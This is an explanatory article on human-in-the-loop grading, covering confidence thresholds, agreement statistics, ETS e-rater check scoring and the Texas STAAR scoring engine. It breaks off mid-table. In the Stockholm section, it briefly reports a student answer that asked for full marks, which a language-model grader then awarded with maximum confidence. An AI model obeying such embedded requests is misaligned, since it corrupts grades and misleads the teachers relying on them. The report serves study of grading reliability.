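# Human-in-the-loop grading: which work the machine grades alone and which goes to a human expert

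## How grading is divided between machines and human experts

In human-in-the-loop grading, software assigns some grades alone and humans assign, review or audit the others. Schools, universities and testing agencies use it for work that can't be graded with an answer key, such as short written answers, essays and worked solutions in mathematics. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can grade such work in seconds, but they get some of it wrong. Having experts regrade everything would cancel the time saved, so the software grades the cases it can handle reliably and passes the rest to people.

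The idea is older than LLMs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to two 1970 papers, by Chow and by Hellman, on classifiers that can decline to make a prediction when an error is likely. In grading, a human then takes over. This helps only if the answers sent to humans are the ones the machine would grade wrongly, and if the humans grade them more accurately.

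### One answer, from submission to grade

*CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Stockholm University that grades short exam answers in a master's course on data mining. To show the steps, the researchers wrote a sample answer to a question worth 3 marks and followed it through the system.

The language model first computes how likely each possible grade (0, 1, 2 or 3) is for this answer. The software converts the four likelihoods into probabilities that add up to 1 and picks the grade with the highest probability, which here is 1 mark at 0.34. This probability serves as the confidence score, which is meant to measure how likely the machine's grade is to be right. An even split over four grades would give each one 0.25, so 0.34 is a weak preference.

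The Stockholm team had set the threshold, the confidence below which work goes to a human, at 0.50. The machine's confidence in this answer is 0.34, so the system routes it to the teacher. The teacher sees the machine's grade, the words that influenced it most and a draft of feedback for the student, and then confirms or changes the mark. If the confidence had been 0.50 or more, the system would have accepted the mark without a teacher's review.

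The researchers also ran the system on 180 real answers from the course's 2025 exam. It kept 151 and routed 29 to the teacher, for a coverage (the share of grading decisions left to the machine) of 84%. The machine's mark equalled the teacher's on 82.1% of the kept answers and only 34.5% of the routed ones, so the confidence score did help separate the answers the machine graded well from those it graded poorly. Still, of the twelve machine marks that were off by two or more, three were on kept answers. A threshold of 0.60 would have routed two of those three, but the teacher would have had 24 more answers to grade.

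Some mistakes get past any confidence threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the training data. A score based on how strongly the model favors one grade over the others mostly detects ambiguity. Raikote and colleagues saw this difference when they tested an answer that explicitly requested full marks. A version of the grader that they had not adapted enough to the course gave the answer full marks with maximum confidence.

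### What the humans do

A human in the loop can have one of three jobs, and much depends on which.

In blind grading, the human expert grades the routed answer without seeing the machine's grade. The two grades are then independent, so comparing them is a fair test of whether the expert and the machine agree.

In review, the human sees the machine's grade and confirms or corrects it, as the teacher does in Stockholm. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes the same division of labour, in which the model proposes scores and feedback and the instructor remains responsible for the final decision. Review looks quicker, but it exposes the human to two kinds of error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence should have led to a correction. A teacher shows this bias by confirming "1 out of 3" when the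 second half of the answer plainly earns another mark. Anchoring is the tendency to move one's own estimate towards a number one has already seen. A teacher who would have given 3 marks unprompted, but sees a 1 and settles on 2, has corrected the machine too little. A colleague's pencilled mark could have the same effect. An experiment in Greece examined how often teachers let a wrong grade stand. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Learning When to Defer to Humans for Short Answer Grading*, avoid the risk by telling the human only that the machine has passed the answer on.

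The third job is to grade a random sample of machine-graded work to estimate the machine's error rate. Blind grading and review of routed answers miss the machine's confident mistakes, because nobody looks at the answers it kept. English exam boards already run comparable checks on their human examiners. *Marking consistency metrics*, a study by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira for England's exam regulator Ofqual, describes how the boards slip answers that senior examiners have already marked into an examiner's queue, typically at a rate of about 5%, without telling the examiner which ones they are. Some boards also have two examiners mark randomly chosen answers blind. An audit needs a fairly large sample to estimate the error rate precisely. If graders find 8 errors in a sample of 200 kept answers, the best estimate of the error rate is 4%, but the result is compatible with anything from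 about 2% to 8%.

### Exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa

Nearly every study of machine grading uses two measures. Exact agreement is the share of responses to which two graders give the same score, and it counts all disagreements equally, whatever their size. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for chance agreement and penalises large differences more than small ones; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

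Suppose a human and two machines, A and B, each score the same 100 answers with 0, 1 or 2 marks. The table shows how many answers fall into each combination.

| Human's score | A gives 0 | A gives 1 | A gives 2 | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Machines A and B each match the human's mark on 80 of 100 answers, so both have 80% exact agreement. But A is off by only one mark on each of the other 20, while B gives full marks to ten answers that the human scored 0 and gives 0 to ten that the human scored 2.

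The recipe for QWK, which *DSBench* (2024) sets out for an essay-scoring task, charges each miss the square of its size. A miss by one mark costs 1 and a miss by two costs 4, which gives A a penalty of 20 × 1 = 20 and B a penalty of 20 × 4 = 80. The next step is to work out what chance alone would produce. Human and machine each hand out 30 zeros, 40 ones and 30 twos. If they did so without regard to the answers, one would expect 48 misses by one mark and 18 by two, for a penalty of 48 + 72 = 120. QWK is 1 minus the observed penalty divided by the chance penalty:

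- Machine A: 1 − 20/120 = 0.83
- Machine B: 1 − 80/120 = 0.33

QWK's correction for chance matters most when nearly all answers get the same score. If the human gives 1 mark to 90 answers out of 100, a machine that gives 1 mark to all 100 reaches 90% exact agreement but a QWK of 0. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) calls exact agreement the less reliable statistic because uneven score distributions can skew it.

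QWK too depends on how the scores are distributed and on the length of the scale, as *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) points out, so a QWK of 0.80 on one exam is not equivalent to 0.80 on another. Its penalty also depends only on the size of the error, even though a one-mark error at the pass mark can matter more to a student than a two-mark error far above it.

When some answers are sent to human experts, readers also need to know which answers a performance figure covers. *Scoring with Confidence?* (Bexte, Horbach and colleagues, 2024) measures performance only on the answers the machine grades. Counting the answers sent to experts as correct would raise the overall figure, but some students would still get much worse grading than others.

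### Agreement with a human is not the same as being right

Both measures compare the machine with a person, and people disagree with each other. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), qualified teachers who marked short school answers as either correct or incorrect agreed 87% of the time. They mostly disagreed on answers that had some of the right information but left out something important or added something wrong.

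The reliability of human grading varies widely between whole qualifications. Using data from England's 2017 exams, Rhead and colleagues estimated the probability that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the one that would follow from the senior examiners' marks. The probability ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one in English language and literature. This test is strict because it allows only one correct mark per answer, and in every qualification the probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95. Still, a machine that gave the definitive grade 60% of the time in that English qualification would do so more often than the human process does.

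In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, also for Ofqual, Morin, Black and colleagues investigated why examiners give different marks to the same answer. They had experienced examiners mark the same scripts and then discuss the answers on which the marks had varied. Some of the variation arose because examiners misapplied the mark scheme or lost attention. For example, one biology answer could earn credit for the word "vasoconstricts" although the student had written that the blood, not the blood vessels, did so. But much of the variation arose because the student's meaning was unclear or the mark scheme was too loose to determine what the answer was worth. Sometimes an answer mixed right and wrong points, as when one student named two correct features of fungal cells and added two wrong ones. Some examiners gave 2 marks and others took one off, and it was unclear from the scheme which was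 right. Unclear answers played a part in 51 of the 64 biology cases, and loose definitions of quality in 48 of the 56 English ones. The scripts came from exams for which schools had requested a review of the marking, so they were probably harder to mark than most.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 Thai bar exam answers, using the same reference answers and grading rules. All 29 graders gave similar scores on ten of the answers. They disagreed on a question about company directors, where the rules do not settle how much credit a correct conclusion earns if the candidate omits the decisive section of the statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or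 near the majority's range, and none reproduced the strict reading. A model chosen for its agreement with this panel would look excellent, but its agreement figure would not show whether the strict examiner was right.

Two graders can agree more often without being more accurate. If each marks answers right or wrong with 90% accuracy and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of answers (both are correct on 81% and both are wrong on 1%). If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every answer, but each is still correct on only 90%.

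### When a human grade is worth its cost

A threshold can come from a calculation instead of a guess. Let p be the probability that the machine's grade is right, L the cost of a wrong grade and h the cost of a human grade, and assume for now that the human grade is always correct. Letting the machine's grade stand costs (1 − p)L on average. Sending the answer to a human costs h. So the system should route when

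(1 − p)L > h, which is the same as p < 1 − h/L.

If a wrong grade costs L = 20 and a human grade costs h = 2, the threshold is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. When the machine's probability of being right is p = 0.85, the expected loss is 0.15 × 20 = 3, which is more than the human's cost of 2, so the answer goes to the human. At p = 0.95 the expected loss is 1, and the machine's grade stands. This is Chow's 1970 rule applied to grading. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses the cost of rejection as a fraction of the cost of an error, so a fraction of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8. The rule can also be used to work out what costs a given threshold assumes. Stockholm's threshold of 0.50, for example, makes sense if a wrong mark costs only twice as much as a teacher's grade.

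All this requires p to be calibrated, meaning that the machine's stated confidence must match its actual accuracy. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) write in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* that a confidence of 0.8 should correspond to 80% accuracy. If a machine reports 0.95 confidence on a set of answers but grades only 80% of them correctly, all its grades pass a threshold of 0.90, including the wrong ones. Calibration on one exam also can't be relied on for the next. Raikote and colleagues calibrated their grader on earlier years of the same course, but it was overconfident on the new exam, and they had to recalibrate it on answers from that exam that the teacher had already graded.

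The assumption that the human expert is never wrong is common but harder to defend. Muric and Minton (2026) make it openly in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, and their finding that human review has diminishing returns follows from it. For a yes-or-no decision, preventing one error takes two reviews on average when the machine's answer has a 0.5 probability of being correct, and twenty when that probability is 0.95.

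If the human is right with probability q, routing costs h + (1 − q)L and is worthwhile only when (q − p)L > h. With the same costs and q = 0.92, the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.82. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that when the human's time is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine. The best threshold therefore depends on how accurate humans are on that kind of answer, which the machine's confidence score doesn't measure.

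Assuming that human graders are always right can considerably inflate a system's measured accuracy. Li and colleagues tested their system on middle-school physics answers, where the machine alone graded 62% correctly and human graders 93%. The system also reached 93% when it sent 65% of the answers to humans, but the test counted every one of those answers as correctly graded. If the humans had graded 93% of them correctly, the total would have been about 88%.

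### Accuracy and time in a worked example

Suppose a machine grades 90% of 10,000 answers correctly. It keeps the 7,000 answers on which its confidence is highest and sends the other 3,000 to human experts. Its grades are correct for 96% of the answers it keeps and 76% of those it sends to the experts. The share sent to experts is slightly larger than in the Texas state tests, where a quarter of written answers go to humans.

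| | Answers | Right if the machine grades all | Right if humans get 92% of routed answers | Right if humans get 85% of routed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 7,000 | 6,720 | 6,720 | 6,720 |
| Routed | 3,000 | 2,280 | 2,760 | 2,550 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,000 (90.0%) | 9,480 (94.8%) | 9,270 (92.7%) |

The 280 errors among the kept answers stay in every column. Even perfect humans could not lift the total above 97.2%.

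Whether 92% or 85% is more accurate depends on whether the answers that are hard for the machine are hard for people too. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) found that agreement between machines and humans fell sharply on partly correct answers while agreement between two humans held steady, which favours the higher figure. But partly correct answers were also the ones the teachers disagreed on in *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* Because the evidence is mixed, a school would have to measure this on its own exams.

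The difference can decide whether routing is worthwhile. With L = 20 and h = 2, letting the machine grade an answer that would otherwise be routed costs 0.24 × 20 = 4.8 on average. Routing it to a human who is right 92% of the time costs 2 + 0.08 × 20 = 3.6, but if the human is right only 85% of the time, the cost is 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 5.0. In the 85% case, routing still raises total accuracy by 2.7 points, but it costs more than leaving the answers to the machine.

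The time saved can be smaller than the share of answers the machine grades. Suppose the machine grades 70% of 10,000 answers. If the 3,000 routed to experts take twice the average time, they use as much time as 6,000 average ones, and the saving is 40%. Harder cases do take longer. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three people made each of 2,100 scoring decisions, and they took markedly longer on the tenth of decisions where they split than on the unanimous ones. Auditing 350 of the machine-graded answers would also take time, bringing the saving down to about 38%.

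The grading that humans do before the machine starts may reduce the savings more than anything else. Li and colleagues included this work when they calculated their system's saving. Experts had already labelled 1,322 of the 4,703 answers in the collection to build and test the system, which would then send 65% of the remaining answers to experts, so the saving over the whole collection was 25%. In the Stockholm test, 796 of the exam's 976 answers, already marked by the teacher, were used to adapt and calibrate the grader. The machine then graded 151 answers alone, or 15% of the exam.

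## Admissions essays: a second human reads when human and machine disagree

The Stockholm grader uses its own confidence to identify hard answers. The large admissions tests instead have a human and a machine score each essay separately, and a second human reads it if the scores are too far apart. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American nonprofit that runs the GRE for graduate admissions and the TOEFL for learners of English, built its essay scoring on this rule, with a program called e-rater as the machine.

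E-rater is far simpler than a language model. It measures features of an essay, such as the proportion of grammatical errors, the complexity of the vocabulary and signs of organisation, and combines them in a formula whose weights come from essays that humans have already scored. ETS acknowledges on its *e-rater Scoring Engine* page that the program can't read. It considers e-rater suitable for essays scored on the quality of the writing, not on whether their claims are correct. On one GRE task and one TOEFL task of this kind, ETS researchers found that e-rater agreed with a human rater more closely than two human raters agreed with each other.

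Until 1999, only college teachers graded essays on the GMAT, the business school admissions test. After that, a human and the e-rater program each scored every essay on a six-point scale. According to Syvum's *Scoring Information*, a test-preparation page, the same score or adjacent scores counted as agreement. The GRE began using e-rater in 2008 with a tighter limit of half a point between the two scores, and ETS also adopted e-rater for the TOEFL.

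### From two scores to a final score

The GRE rule of 2008, which the test-preparation company PowerScore describes, worked like this:

1. A human reads the essay and scores it from 0 to 6.
2. E-rater scores the same essay on the same scale.
3. If the two scores differ by less than 0.5, the human's score is final.
4. If they differ by 0.5 or more, the essay goes to a second human, and the average of the two humans' scores becomes final.
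5. If the two humans are more than a point apart, yet another human scores the essay.

E-rater's score is a check score, used only to decide whether the essay needs another reader, and it doesn't count toward the final score. The alternative is a contributing score, which does count. Under that rule, as PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* explains it, the final score is the average of the human and machine scores when they "closely agree". When they don't, a second human reads the essay and the machine's score is not counted.

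The table applies both rules to three invented essays, with a permitted difference of just under half a point.

| First human | E-rater | Second human | Final score if e-rater only checks | Final score if e-rater contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | not needed | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With the same limit, both rules send the same essays to a second human. Their results differ only on essays where the human and machine scores are close, which is most essays.

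The argument for counting the machine's score toward the final score is that a single human reading is noisy. A tired or harsh reader can be 0.4 points off without triggering a second reading, and averaging with the machine's score halves that error. People and programs may also be good at different things. My Speaking Score's *Humans vs Machines in TOEFL Speaking Scoring* quotes a study of spoken TOEFL answers suggesting that machines could measure specific features of language consistently while humans judge broader qualities. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) compared six ways of computing the final score on six samples of essays, and made the case that the GRE should count the machine's score instead of using it only as a check.

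The argument against averaging is that it also brings the machine's errors into the result. If e-rater scores a certain kind of essay 0.4 points too high and the human scores it correctly, the final score stays correct when e-rater's score is used only as a check. When the two scores are averaged, the final score is 0.2 points too high, and no second human reads the essay.

### Which rule each test uses now

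The GMAT is no longer an ETS test, and its current version has no essay.

ETS's *Interpreting Your GRE Scores* (2026–27) states that the evaluation of an essay includes a score from e-rater, but it gives no permitted difference between scores and no rule for combining them. PrepScholar and Manhattan Review's *GRE Scoring* both say that e-rater's score contributes to the final score. Breyer and colleagues still described check scoring as the operational rule in 2017, so if the test-preparation companies are right, ETS changed the rule after that. The companies' account is more likely to describe the current rule, but ETS's own pages don't confirm it.

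The choice matters more than it used to because ETS cut the GRE from two essays to one in September 2023. A small error in that essay's score is no longer averaged with the score of a second essay.

The TOEFL has moved from routing by disagreement to routing by the engine's own confidence, as in the Texas state tests. ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024) describes the earlier process, in which the AI and a human both evaluated every response and a second human reviewed it if they disagreed. In the new version of the test, introduced in January 2026, an AI engine will score the writing and speaking, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026). Manna (2025) writes in *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* that human raters step in where the engine "lacks confidence" or has difficulty, and that they regularly review a random sample.

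The manual isn't entirely clear about how much of the scoring humans still do. It says more than one rater scores each test taker's responses, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the manual unless the engine counts as a rater. But TOEFL Resources, a site for test takers, quotes another ETS document in which AI "manages most of the scoring" and humans review a sample.

Routing by disagreement still has at least one human read every essay, so it can save at most half the work of two human readings per essay. Letting the engine score alone removes that limit, but then there isn't a human score on every essay to check the engine's against.

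To check the new engine, ETS had two humans score 1,914 writing responses and 1,521 speaking responses. Manna reports correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. For writing, the engine's correlation with the average of the two human scores was 0.86, and the humans' correlation with each other was 0.85. For speaking, the engine's correlation with the human average was 0.89, and the humans' correlation with each other was 0.96.

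These comparisons make the engine look a little closer to a human scorer than it is, because the average of two people's scores is steadier than one person's and so easier to correlate with. If the engine correlates equally well with both humans, its correlation with either one is about 0.83 for writing and 0.88 for speaking. On that assumption, the engine agrees with a human nearly as well as another human does on writing, but clearly less well on speaking.

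### How the permitted difference changes the workload and the scores

A tighter limit on the difference between the human and machine scores sends more essays to a second human. PowerScore reports that e-rater's score was within one point of the human's on about 95% of Argument essays and 97% of Issue essays on the GRE, which then had one of each. At those rates, a one-point limit would send about 5% of Argument essays and 3% of Issue essays to a second human.

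If the differences between human and machine scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, a limit of half a point would send about 33% of Argument essays and 28% of Issue essays to a second reader. For 100 Argument essays, the one-point limit needs 105 human readings and the half-point limit 133, compared with 200 if two humans read every essay. Halving the permitted difference would therefore multiply the second readings by more than six. This is a rough calculation, not an ETS result.

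The extra human readings also protect scores from bias in the machine. For *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Attali, Williamson and colleagues, 2014), ETS researchers deliberately biased e-rater to simulate training it on a less able group of test takers. When e-rater was used as a check score, the need for extra human readings rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement on the overall writing score also rose. This is probably because a biased machine disagrees with humans more often, so more essays get two human readings, and the average of two readings is more reliable than one.

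When the machine's score is used only to check the human's, much of the machine's bias leads to extra readings by humans. If the machine's score also counts towards the student's score, the same bias leads to an extra reading only when it pushes the difference between the two scores past the permitted limit. Otherwise, it changes the student's score. An organisation that switches from using the machine's score as a check to counting it therefore needs a better machine, even if the permitted difference stays the same.

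### Groups that humans and e-rater scored differently

Human and machine scores can agree on average even when the machine is too generous to some groups and too harsh to others. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), an ETS study of the GRE, reports notable gaps between average human and machine scores for certain demographic groups, in data from before the test's major revision. The study combined statistical analysis with human review of essays to work out whether e-rater, the human raters or both were at fault. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, one difference it found was that e-rater seemed less severe than humans on language.

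The TOEFL had a similar problem. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* recounts a 2012 study in which e-rater tended to give higher scores than humans did to test takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Some of them may have memorised well-structured paragraphs. A human easily notices when such a paragraph is irrelevant to the question, but a program that measures structure and grammar may reward it.

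ETS's main protection was its rule of using e-rater as a check score, with a limit on how far it could differ from the human score. Ramineni and Williamson found that on the GRE this rule prevented harm to test takers' scores, both on single essays and on the test as a whole, as one would expect when only human scores count.

Even a machine score used only as a check isn't perfectly neutral. Suppose e-rater scores a group 0.4 points too high. If a human scores a member of that group too harshly, the gap between the two scores widens and a second human reads the essay. If the human is too lenient, the scores move closer together and the lenient score stands. The group's harsh scores therefore get corrected more often than its lenient ones. The effect is probably small, but adjusting the permitted difference wouldn't remove it, because e-rater's error would still affect which essays get a second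 reading.

Changing the scoring formula can reduce some biases. In *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) compared a separate formula for each essay question, one formula for all questions, and one formula with a constant that varied by question. A constant can correct a machine that is too harsh on a particular question, but not one that is too harsh on a particular group answering that question. For the new TOEFL engine, Manna writes that ETS tests each model's fairness across subgroups and retrains models that fall short. The writing engine also measures how similar a response is to the question, which should make memorised, off-topic paragraphs less likely to raise a score.

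### GPT-4o and the missing top scores

ETS later ran a comparable test on a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024 and is now several generations old. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) had the model score essays that expert raters had already scored. "Zero-shot" means that the model was given the scoring guide but no graded examples. ETS used the scores only for research.

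American students in grades 8 to 12 wrote the 13,121 essays between 2015 and 2019, on questions such as whether schools should allow mobile phones. Before publication, the researchers shared their results with Jill Barshay, a reporter at the education news outlet The Hechinger Report, and FutureEd carries her column about them. On a scale from 1 to 6, humans gave the essays an average of 3.7 and GPT-4o gave them 2.8. Humans gave 732 essays the top score, while GPT-4o gave it to three.

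The gap between the human and machine averages was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students. For Asian American students it was about 1.1, with a human average of 4.3 and a machine average of 3.2, though they still had the highest average under both. Neither the human raters nor the model had information about students' ethnicity.

The researchers didn't know why the model treated the groups differently. A model that almost never gives a 6 will lower scores most for whichever group earns the most 6s from human readers, so the difference may have had little to do with ethnicity. It could also have come from a bias against something in how Asian American students write. Strong writers would lose marks in either case, but comparing only essays with the same human score would help to tell the two explanations apart.

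This version of GPT-4o would have been nearly useless as the second scorer in ETS's procedure. Its average distance from the human scores was larger than the GRE's half-point limit, so it would have sent most essays to a second reader. Adding 0.9 points to every machine score would correct the average and sharply reduce the number of extra readings. But it would leave Asian American students about 0.2 points short, a gap too small to trigger a second reading on most essays. It also wouldn't reliably restore the missing top scores, because the model gave many of those essays the same score as weaker ones. FutureEd notes that giving the model a few graded examples or changing the prompt might have reduced both problems.

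### Errors that both scorers share

Routing by disagreement can only catch errors when the human and machine scores differ. If both give a 5 to an essay that deserves a 3, no second human reads it. The final score is 5 whether the machine's score is used only as a check or is averaged with the human's.

A second human reads an essay only when the human and machine scores disagree, so an error that both scorers make goes uncorrected. How often this happens depends on how closely their errors are related. If each scorer is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will on average both be wrong on one essay in 100 and disagree on 18. If they instead make the same error on five essays, those five go uncorrected and only ten go to another reader. A manager who looked only at the disagreement rate would therefore prefer the pair that lets more errors through.

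Human raters and scoring engines are likely to make related errors on essays. ETS trains its engines to reproduce human scores, so a habit common among raters can end up in the formula. If raters score long essays too generously, for example, an engine that counts sentences can learn to do the same. Both may also overrate a fluent essay built on a false claim, because E-rater doesn't check facts and a human reading quickly may not either.

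When the human and the machine make the same error, such as being too impressed by length, finding it takes someone who judges the essay differently, such as a senior examiner with more time, or evidence from outside the test, such as how well the student later writes at university. A third rater with the same training may make the same error, and so may the raters who review a random sample of machine-scored essays.

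## The Texas state tests: a quarter of written answers go to humans

Texas uses a confidence score to divide millions of exam answers between a scoring engine and people. Its public school students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) every year from third grade into high school. Since December 2023, the engine has scored every written answer in English first, and people have then scored about a quarter of them. People still score all written answers on the Spanish versions. The results count towards high school graduation and towards the A-to-F ratings that can lead the state to take over a school district.

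The state began using the engine after it redesigned the tests in 2023 and increased the number of written questions six- or sevenfold, The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024. Each redesigned reading and language arts test has three written questions. Students rewrite a sentence or two for 1 point, answer a question about a text for 2 points, and write an essay for up to 10. When people score an essay, two readers each give it 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions, such as grammar and spelling, and the student gets the sum of both readers' points.

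The engine comes from Cambium Assessment. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency's technical account of the spring 2024 tests, describes a program that combines measures of writing quality with measures of meaning and learns from answers that people have already scored. It isn't a chatbot. For each part of an essay it runs two models, one trained on the first human reader's scores and one on the second's. Suppose the first model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to scores of 0, 1 and 2 for conventions, and the second gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A total of 3 can be 1 + 2 or 2 + 1, so its probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. No other total is as likely, so the essay gets 3 out of 4 for conventions.

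In spring 2024 the state scored 9,690,388 reading and language arts answers with this system. Humans gave the final score on 2,737,524 of them, or 28.2%, and the engine scored the other 71.8%. The agency also gives 71.8% later on, but the figure in its introduction is 72.2%, which can't be right because the two shares would add up to more than 100%.

### Three routes to a human, and one to an automatic zero

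The engine first looks for answers that get zero outright. These include blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mostly in Spanish, and the same text pasted over and over. An essay also gets zero if it has eight words or fewer, or if at least 80% of it matches the reading passage, the question or the directions.

About 10% of essays, or some 320,000, got a zero this way without a human reading them, and in third grade the share was close to 16%. The random check described below seems to have left them out too, because it covered only 8.5% of third-grade essays, about a tenth of those that remained after the automatic zeros. Most of these zeros are probably right, since human scorers also give no credit for blank or insufficient answers. But the state had no running estimate of how often they were wrong, and a student's only remedy was an appeal. The Texas Education Agency's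 public description, *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), says that answers the engine marks with such codes go to trained human scorers, but in spring 2024 six of the nine codes led straight to a zero.

The remaining answers could reach a human in three ways. The agency counts each answer under only one of them.

| Route to a human | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 634,980 (9.8%) | 291,526 (9.0%) |
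| Code for an unusual response | 103,508 (1.6%) | 118,963 (3.7%) |
| Low confidence | 1,056,934 (16.3%) | 531,613 (16.5%) |
| All routes | 1,795,422 (27.8%) | 942,102 (29.2%) |

The state uses the random sample to audit the engine. On short answers, it wants the engine's rate of exact agreement with humans to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two humans, and it reviews the results daily. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers if the engine falls short. Such a check helps only if someone acts on the results in time, which didn't happen in Massachusetts in 2025.

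Three codes for unusual responses send an answer to an expert scorer. The first marks answers with many words missing from the engine's training data. Experts gave 97% to 100% of these a zero, so the agency is considering leaving them to the engine. The second covers essays with odd scores, either because the two models were more than a point apart or because a very short essay scored above the minimum. The first of these conditions routes essays by disagreement, as with the admissions essays, except that both scorers are machines. It found essays that did need a human reader. In sixth grade, experts gave 48% of them a zero for ideas and 7% full marks. The third code marks answers that the engine predicts a human would call unscorable. The engine rarely used it because people had labelled too few such answers to train it.

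However an answer reaches a human scorer, the scorer grades it blind, and the human score is final. One person reads each short answer, and a second person reads a quarter of them as a check. Two people normally read each routed essay. An expert settles any disagreement on a short answer and any gap of more than one point on either part of an essay.

### How the engine's confidence is worked out

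The Stockholm grader takes its confidence from the probability that the language model gives to the chosen mark. Texas instead uses a second statistical model, whose only job is to predict whether the engine's score will match the final human score. Cambium trains it on answers that it has held back from the engine's training, labelling each one 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The method is probit regression:

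P(match) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's describe the pattern of the engine's outputs, and the b's are weights estimated from the held-back answers. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 0.50, 1 becomes 0.84 and 2 becomes 0.98. The agency doesn't list the inputs. For illustration, suppose the only input is the lead, meaning the probability of the most likely score minus that of the second most likely, and the formula is −0.2 + 3 × lead. A lead of 0.6 gives 1.6, or a 95% chance of a match, while a lead of 0.1 gives 0.1, or a 54% chance. This is consistent with the agency's statement that low-confidence answers often sit on the border between two scores, where the lead would be small.

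Each essay gets two scores, one for ideas and one for conventions, so Cambium puts the two confidence values on a common scale and adds them. A high value for one can therefore offset a low value for the other. An essay at +1.5 for ideas and −1.5 for conventions has an average total, so the engine may grade it alone even though confidence in its conventions score is low.

The state then converts confidence into percentiles and sends an answer to a human if its confidence falls below the 10th percentile for that question. This makes the threshold a quota that sends human scorers some answers to every question, easy or hard, without guaranteeing any particular accuracy on the answers the engine keeps.

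On a ninth-grade sentence-rewriting task, the engine matched the human score on 95.1% of the 75,321 answers that went to humans for low confidence. On a fourth-grade reading question, it matched on only 72.4% of a random sample, yet it graded most answers to that question alone. A fixed probability threshold would have moved human effort from the first question to the second. That may not have helped, because two human scorers agreed on only 67.9% of the fourth-grade answers.

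### Two models in succession

A cut at the 10th percentile should route about 10% of answers to humans, but low confidence sent over 16% to them. This is mainly because Texas used two successive versions of the engine on the same answers.

Cambium built the first version from field tests and earlier exams in 2022 and 2023, so that it was ready when testing began on 7 April 2024. A few days after testing ended on 19 April, Cambium trained a new version on the answers from the random sample that humans had scored by then. It used 70% of these answers to train the models, 15% to combine the models, and the remaining 15% to test the result and build the confidence model. The new version then scored every answer again. The agency's reason for retraining was that live answers show how students write that year and how that year's scorers grade.

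An answer went to a human if either version placed it in the bottom tenth. The total would have been 10% if both versions had flagged the same answers and 20% if they had flagged none in common. The real share fell in between, but on the seventh-grade essay it reached 24.3%, so at least one version must have flagged more than a tenth of the essays. The percentiles came from the held-back answers, not the whole exam, and the Texas Education Agency notes that the retraining data consisted mostly of answers on which two humans had agreed. If those answers were clearer than usual, ordinary ones would fall below the cut more often than planned.

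Human scoring was also slow to produce training data. By the time of the retraining, only 17.4% of the essays in the random sample were usable, and Cambium had only 2,515 for tenth grade. The agency wants hand scores back sooner and is considering routing by the final version alone. That would send fewer answers to humans, so the agency would raise the threshold or enlarge the random sample to keep the human share at 25%.

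### Were the routed answers really harder?

Humans score both the random sample and the low-confidence answers without seeing the engine's scores, so Texas can test whether its routing works. The table gives exact agreement, averaged over the questions in the agency's tables. For essays, it compares one human's score with another's, and each human's score with the corresponding model's.

| | Two humans, random sample | Two humans, low confidence | Engine and human, random sample | Engine and human, low confidence |
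|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, 1 point | 93.9% | 88.5% | 95.7% | 84.7% |
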